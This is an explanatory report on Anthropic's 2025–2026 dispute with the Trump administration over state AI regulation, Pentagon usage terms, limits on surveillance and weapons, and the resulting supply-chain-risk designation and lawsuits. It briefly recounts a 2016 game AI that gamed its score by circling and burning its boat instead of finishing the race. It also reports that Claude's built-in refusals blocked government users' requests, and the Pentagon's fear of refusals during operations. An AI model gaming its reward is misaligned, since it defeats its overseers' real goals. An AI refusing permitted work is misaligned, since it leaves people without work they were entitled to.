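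OpenAI and Google, Anthropic's largest rivals, both lobbied for the ban on state AI laws. This is also not what the theory predicts, because if state regulation protected big AI companies from small ones, they should have welcomed it.

The claim that Anthropic was "principally responsible" for state regulation is weaker still. By Albergotti's count, state legislatures considered about 600 AI bills in 2024 and enacted about 100. Anthropic's support for one California law in 2025 cannot explain those bills.

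It is harder to judge whether Anthropic exaggerates the dangers for profit. Clark's essay recalled a blog post that he and Amodei wrote at OpenAI in December 2016, about an AI that learned to play a boat-racing game. The AI never finished the race because it could score more points by circling and repeatedly setting its boat on fire. Both men were writing about AI pursuing the wrong goal more than four years before they founded Anthropic, which suggests the worry is sincere. Sincere warnings can still be good for business, however, and 404 Media noted that many critics of the AI industry would agree with Sacks that such talk makes AI companies seem more valuable and powerful.

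Sacks had financial interests of his own, and Axios' *New AI battle* (2025) raised the question of hypocrisy because he and others on the White House AI team came from wealthy Silicon Valley firms. His investments are a reason to check his argument against the laws Anthropic supported, though they don't make the argument wrong.

*David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'* (Kahn, 2026) reported that Amodei, later in the same argument, said Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow down the leading AI companies and favor smaller ones. Kahn conceded that large companies usually find regulation easier to comply with, but noted that San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants despite its food-safety rules. Sacks was still making the charge in late 2026, against Amodei's proposals for federal AI legislation, according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026).

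### Anthropic's replies

Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said Anthropic agreed with the administration in many areas. He compared transparency rules to labels on food and medicine, The Decoder reported. He also argued that modest rules now could prevent a restrictive reaction like the one that had held back nuclear power.

Reid Hoffman, the co-founder of LinkedIn and a major Democratic donor, defended Anthropic on October 20 as "one of the good guys". His venture capital firm, Greylock, had invested in the company. Hoffman also criticized unnamed labs whose bots "sometimes go full-fascist", an apparent reference to Musk's xAI. In reply, Sacks called him "the leading funder of lawfare and dirty tricks against President Trump" and Musk agreed, but neither addressed what Hoffman had said about Anthropic's products.

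Amodei released his statement on October 21. He complained of "inaccurate claims" about Anthropic without naming Sacks, and he quoted Vice President JD Vance approvingly on the need to maximize AI's benefits and minimize its harms. As evidence of cooperation, he first cited Anthropic's government work: the July agreement with the Pentagon, the $1 offer through GSA, and the use of Claude at Livermore and on classified networks. He described the Pentagon agreement as worth $200 million, but that was its maximum value.

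Amodei wrote that Anthropic hired from both parties and that its advisory council included senior former Trump officials. He cited a January 2025 study by the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, that found Claude 3.5 Sonnet less politically biased than most other major companies' models. In a Stanford study, users also rated many rival models as more biased. These results are evidence against the idea that Claude was unusually "woke", though the Manhattan Institute tested a model that Anthropic had since replaced.

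The statement did not end the dispute. On December 4 Amodei met Trump administration officials and a bipartisan group of senators in Washington. According to Jones (2025), in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei on relationship-repair tour in DC*, they discussed AI policy, export controls, and the goal Anthropic shared with Trump of America and its democratic allies winning the AI race.

### How much of the criticism concerned defense

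Very little of the administration's criticism concerned Anthropic's defense work. Sacks's October posts were about regulation, startups and party politics, and he did not complain about how the military used Claude or the limits in Anthropic's contracts. The chip dispute involved national security, but it was about which countries could buy American hardware.

The government also kept expanding its use of Claude. Different officials made those purchases, so they don't show that the White House trusted Anthropic. But Sacks cited the approval of the Claude app when he denied targeting the company, and Amodei cited the defense contracts as evidence that the two sides were on good terms. Amodei's statement did not mention that those contracts limited how the military could use Claude.

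One complaint in 2025 concerned Anthropic's limits on how its models could be used. Albergotti (2025) reported in *Anthropic irks White House with limits on models' use* that, in September, two senior officials said the company's refusal to allow some law-enforcement uses had deepened hostility toward it inside the administration. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth brought the "woke AI" complaint into military policy in January 2026.

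## The disagreement over surveillance and weapons limits, August 2025 to January 2026

In September 2025 the Defense Department asked Anthropic to let it use Claude for "all lawful uses". Anthropic eventually agreed to drop most of its restrictions on military use but kept its bans on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The company says both bans had always applied to the department's work. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering and the Pentagon's negotiator, says he inherited a much longer list of prohibitions, including one on planning military strikes. The two accounts conflict less than they appear to, but the contract language that would settle the matter is still secret.

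### What the government addendum allowed

Neither side has published the addendum. Descriptions of it come from Anthropic's court filings, from court orders that rely on those filings, and from interviews Michael gave after the talks collapsed. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) draws on more than 400 pages of paperwork from the July 2025 agreements, which the outlet obtained through a Freedom of Information Act lawsuit. The government heavily redacted many of the pages, and the article quotes no usage limits from Anthropic's agreement.

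According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Anthropic's terms by January 2026 let the Defense Department use Claude for foreign intelligence analysis, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection. Anthropic had apparently relaxed its terms since June 2024, when it announced the first exceptions but kept its ban on malicious cyber operations.

Suppose a military analyst has thousands of messages that a US agency lawfully intercepted from a foreign army, and asks Claude to translate them and look for signs of a coming attack. The Usage Policy would not let a civilian customer do this, but Anthropic says in its complaint that the addendum permits analysis of lawfully collected foreign intelligence. Suppose instead that a contractor for a federal police agency has the location records and social media posts of thousands of people in Ohio, and asks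 Claude to pick out the people agents should watch. The technical work is much the same, and the agency may have a legal right to the data. But Anthropic's policy restricts surveillance, and the foreign-intelligence exception does not cover people in Ohio.

### Refusals to law-enforcement contractors

In September 2025, Albergotti reported that Anthropic had recently turned down requests from contractors working with federal law-enforcement agencies because it would not make an exception to its policy for tasks such as surveillance of US citizens. The policy limited what the FBI, the Secret Service, and Immigration and Customs Enforcement could do with Claude. Officials said that in some cases Claude was the only top-tier model cleared for top secret work, which left those contractors without a good substitute.

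The officials suspected Anthropic of enforcing its rules selectively, based on politics, and of using vague terms that it could interpret broadly. One of them said the company was making a moral judgment about how law-enforcement agencies do their jobs. Anthropic declined to comment.

Anthropic had just rewritten this part of its policy. The old version included exceptions for back-office tools and analytical applications, which sometimes made it hard to tell what the company permitted. According to Anthropic's *Usage policy update* (2025), published on August 15, the new wording clarified the policy without changing what it allowed. Anthropic continued to restrict surveillance, tracking, profiling and biometric monitoring, which identifies people by physical features such as their faces. The new wording took effect on September 15, two days before Albergotti's article, so the refusals probably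 happened under the old wording.

The complaint about vagueness has some merit. Albergotti noted that the policy did not define "domestic surveillance" in a law-enforcement context, so a contractor could not easily tell whether searching a suspect's seized phone, for example, would count. OpenAI's policy prohibited "unauthorized monitoring of individuals", which implies that police may monitor people when the law authorizes it. This wording is not much more precise, since it does not specify whose authorization counts. But an agency with a warrant would have a good argument that OpenAI's policy allowed the monitoring, while Anthropic might not accept a warrant as sufficient.

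The charge of selective enforcement is weaker. Albergotti's article gives no example of Anthropic allowing one agency to do what it had refused another, and describes the company's position as long-standing. Anthropic's 2023 rules banned covert tracking and predictive policing more than a year before Trump returned to office.

### Michael's 25 pages

Michael took over the Pentagon's AI portfolio in August 2025 and read the contracts that came with it. He told Pirate Wires (2026), an online publication about technology and politics, that Anthropic's had "25 pages of terms and conditions of things I can't do". He said one term barred the military from using Claude to plan kinetic strikes, such as missile or bomb attacks.

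Anthropic's complaint gives a different impression by listing "supporting military operations" among Claude's defense uses. Still, a ban on planning strikes would fit the company's earlier bans on weapons use and "battlefield management applications". Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), filed in a second lawsuit, also acknowledged wider restrictions, saying that the terms broadly prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and domestic mass surveillance, "among other things".

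It is less clear whether the addendum named those two uses before the talks began. Anthropic says in its complaint that the Usage Policy has "by its terms" always prohibited both. The 2023 and 2024 policies named neither, though their wider bans would have covered both. Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan was more careful in a sworn declaration, which the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California quoted in March 2026. He said that since March 2025 the addendum had "imposed broad restrictions that would have prohibited" both uses. In its August order, the court said more flatly that the department's terms prohibited them "at all times", but it also relied on Anthropic's evidence.

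In its brief, Anthropic describes the two limits as "explicit conditions" that it wanted to keep in the negotiations from September 2025. Most likely, the addendum began with broad bans, and Anthropic spelled out the two narrower ones when it offered to give up the rest. If so, Anthropic is right that the department had never had permission for either use, and the contract also forbade much more, as Michael says.

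Narrowing the bans was a real concession. Investigators who used Claude to follow one American suspect under a warrant could violate a general ban on domestic surveillance, but not a ban on mass surveillance.

### Whether the terms came from the Biden years

Michael blamed the terms on the "Biden people" who signed the initial Anthropic deals and were, he said, "asleep at the wheel". The dates only partly fit his account. The first exceptions and the Palantir partnership date from 2024, when Joe Biden was president. But the Pentagon began using Claude Gov, under the addendum, in March 2025, two months into Trump's second term. CDAO announced its own agreement with Anthropic on July 14, 2025, about a month before Michael took over.

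Trump's Pentagon accepted limits on Claude Gov and then signed a new agreement with Anthropic, even if some of the officials involved had stayed on from the previous administration and copied older terms. Anthropic says in its brief that, to its knowledge, the department did not object to the restrictions when it began using Claude Gov.

### From one platform to every deployment

Anthropic and the Pentagon began talks in September 2025 about a version of Claude for GenAI.mil, the department's internal platform for commercial AI models. Hegseth announced the platform in December with Google's Gemini as its first model. The department asked Anthropic to remove its Usage Policy and accept "all lawful uses" by the department, its contractors and its subcontractors. Michael says he was renegotiating with every AI supplier to remove what he called "crazy terms".

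Later in 2025, according to Anthropic's complaint, the department extended the demand to all current and future deployments of Claude and sent draft contract language. A refusal, which until then would have kept Anthropic off a new platform, now endangered the classified work that the military was already doing with Claude through Palantir. Michael and Amodei began exchanging emails and draft terms on December 4.

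Anthropic gave different kinds of reasons for its limits on surveillance and weapons. For the weapons limit, it said it had not trained or tested Claude for lethal autonomous warfare, and that an error could kill American troops or civilians. This was a judgment about Claude's current abilities, so Anthropic could change its mind as models improved.

Anthropic's objection to surveillance was also partly about errors, because Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. Its larger concern was that Congress wrote the surveillance laws before AI could analyze personal information on a large scale. Amodei argued that the government could buy publicly available data and use AI to work out the attitudes and loyalties of much of the population. A better model would make this easier, so only new laws could fully resolve the objection.

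Michael replied that AI companies themselves buy databases and collect data from the internet on a mass scale. The charge of inconsistency is fair, but AI companies don't have the government's power to investigate and arrest people. He also said mass surveillance was not the Pentagon's business: "we're not the FBI". If so, a ban should have had little effect on the department. But he acknowledged that the department uses commercially obtained data to fine-tune its AI and build intelligence profiles, work that a loosely worded ban might have affected.

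The department mainly objected to a supplier setting limits at all. It told Anthropic that it would not let "ANY company dictate the terms" of its operational decisions. Michael argued that laws, department policies and safety tests already restrained the military. Anthropic considered those restraints insufficient. US law does not ban autonomous weapons outright, for example, and the department can rewrite its own policy on them.

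The Intercept's documents somewhat complicate Anthropic's position, because all four July 2025 agreements described refining AI models for intelligence analysis, cybersecurity and "autonomous systems". Sophia Goodfriend, a University of Cambridge researcher who studies military AI, told the outlet that this cast doubt on the limits the companies said they had placed on military use. But an autonomous system need not be a weapon. Anthropic could, for example, help develop a drone that finds its own route without letting it choose whom to kill.

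### The drone and missile scenarios

Michael says he used hypothetical cases to try to show Anthropic's negotiators the problem. In one, hundreds of drones attack a base at night while the troops sleep, and a laser aimed with the help of AI could destroy the drones. By his account, Anthropic agreed to an exception. In another, missiles approach at hypersonic speed, more than five times the speed of sound, and the military has 90 seconds to stop them. Michael says the negotiators told him this might also be an exception, but he should call each time he needed one.

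Anthropic called this account "patently false", but Michael said 20 people in the room could confirm it. In its brief, Anthropic also denies ever asking for a role in approving the department's operational decisions.

Both scenarios involve shooting down machines, which a ban on *lethal* autonomous warfare might not cover. The two sides seem to have disagreed little about them. Michael said Anthropic was open to automation in Golden Dome, the planned missile shield that would operate partly from space. In February 2026, NBC News reported that the company would let the military use its AI for missile defense, and Anthropic cites the article in its complaint.

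The scenarios are better evidence for Michael's practical point about exceptions. He said he could not foresee every exception that a department of three million people might need. An officer with 90 seconds to act has no time to call a supplier. Clearer limits, agreed in advance, would also have addressed that problem.

### The January 2026 memorandum

On January 9, 2026, Hegseth made Michael's negotiating position department policy. In a memorandum on AI strategy, he gave officials 180 days, until about July 8, to put "any lawful use" language into the department's contracts for AI services. One part was headed "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism". In another, Hegseth called for models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications", according to a court order reproduced on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy (2026). After that, Michael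 could hardly give Anthropic two permanent exceptions without departing from department policy.

Three days later, Hegseth said the department was "blowing up" barriers to using AI. He also said it would not use models "that won't allow you to fight wars", which the court understood as a reference to the talks with Anthropic. When he announced that month that xAI's Grok would join GenAI.mil, he criticized "woke AI", a phrase Trump's July 2025 order had used for models with a political slant. Hegseth's complaint was about what a supplier would let the military do, not how a model answers political questions.

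Amodei kept negotiating. On January 15 he sent Michael a detailed explanation of the safeguards Anthropic wanted. He wrote that they came from the company's understanding of how its models behave and fail, and that Anthropic was not second-guessing the department's expertise. He also repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier if it decided Anthropic was the wrong one. In a long essay published that month, he argued for a "hard line" against abuses of AI within democracies.

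### The exchange with Palantir

In early January 2026, US forces raided Venezuela and captured its leader, Nicolás Maduro. Palantir, whose software includes Claude, supported the operation. Afterwards, an Anthropic executive contacted someone at Palantir about Claude's part in the raid, and a senior Palantir executive told the Pentagon about the contact.

Michael described the inquiry to Pirate Wires as an attempt to get classified information. He also said Anthropic had implied that, if it disapproved of how the military used Claude, it might withdraw its software or add a safeguard that blocked an operation. Anthropic called this account false and said it had raised no concerns with its partners outside routine technical discussions. Michael was relying on what Palantir told him, and Palantir had a stake in the dispute because it threatened the company's contracts.

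The exchange alerted the Pentagon to how much it depended on one supplier. Michael says in *Top Pentagon official recalls the ‘whoa moment’* (Ma, 2026) that he worried Claude might fail or refuse a request during the next such operation and leave troops at risk. He took the problem to Hegseth, and says the department's leaders were shocked to find they had no alternative.

Part of that fear had little technical basis. The district court found that Anthropic has no access to Claude once the military deploys it, so the company could not have switched it off during a raid. A refusal by Claude was a more realistic danger. Stanciuc (2026), in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, reports that the appeals court found that restrictions built into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. Amodei had told the department that he knew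 of no case in which Anthropic's usage restrictions had obstructed a military operation. Both can be true, because built-in refusals are separate from the contract's limits and may not have occurred during operations.

The department had been asking for all lawful uses since September, so the Palantir exchange that Michael called the "trigger point" in the talks cannot have started the disagreement.

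### The outcome

The two sides never reached a deal. On February 27, 2026, Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth declared the company a supply chain risk, a label meant mainly for foreign spies and saboteurs. The Pentagon formally applied the label under two laws, which led to cases in two courts. On August 27, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled that the government had illegally retaliated against Anthropic for its speech. On September 25, the federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the designation under the other law. Anthropic asked the full appeals court on October 13 to rehear that case, which was still open in November, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The Pentagon was meanwhile replacing Claude. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads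 off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) described the last stage of that work, and by early October the department said it had stopped using Anthropic's products.
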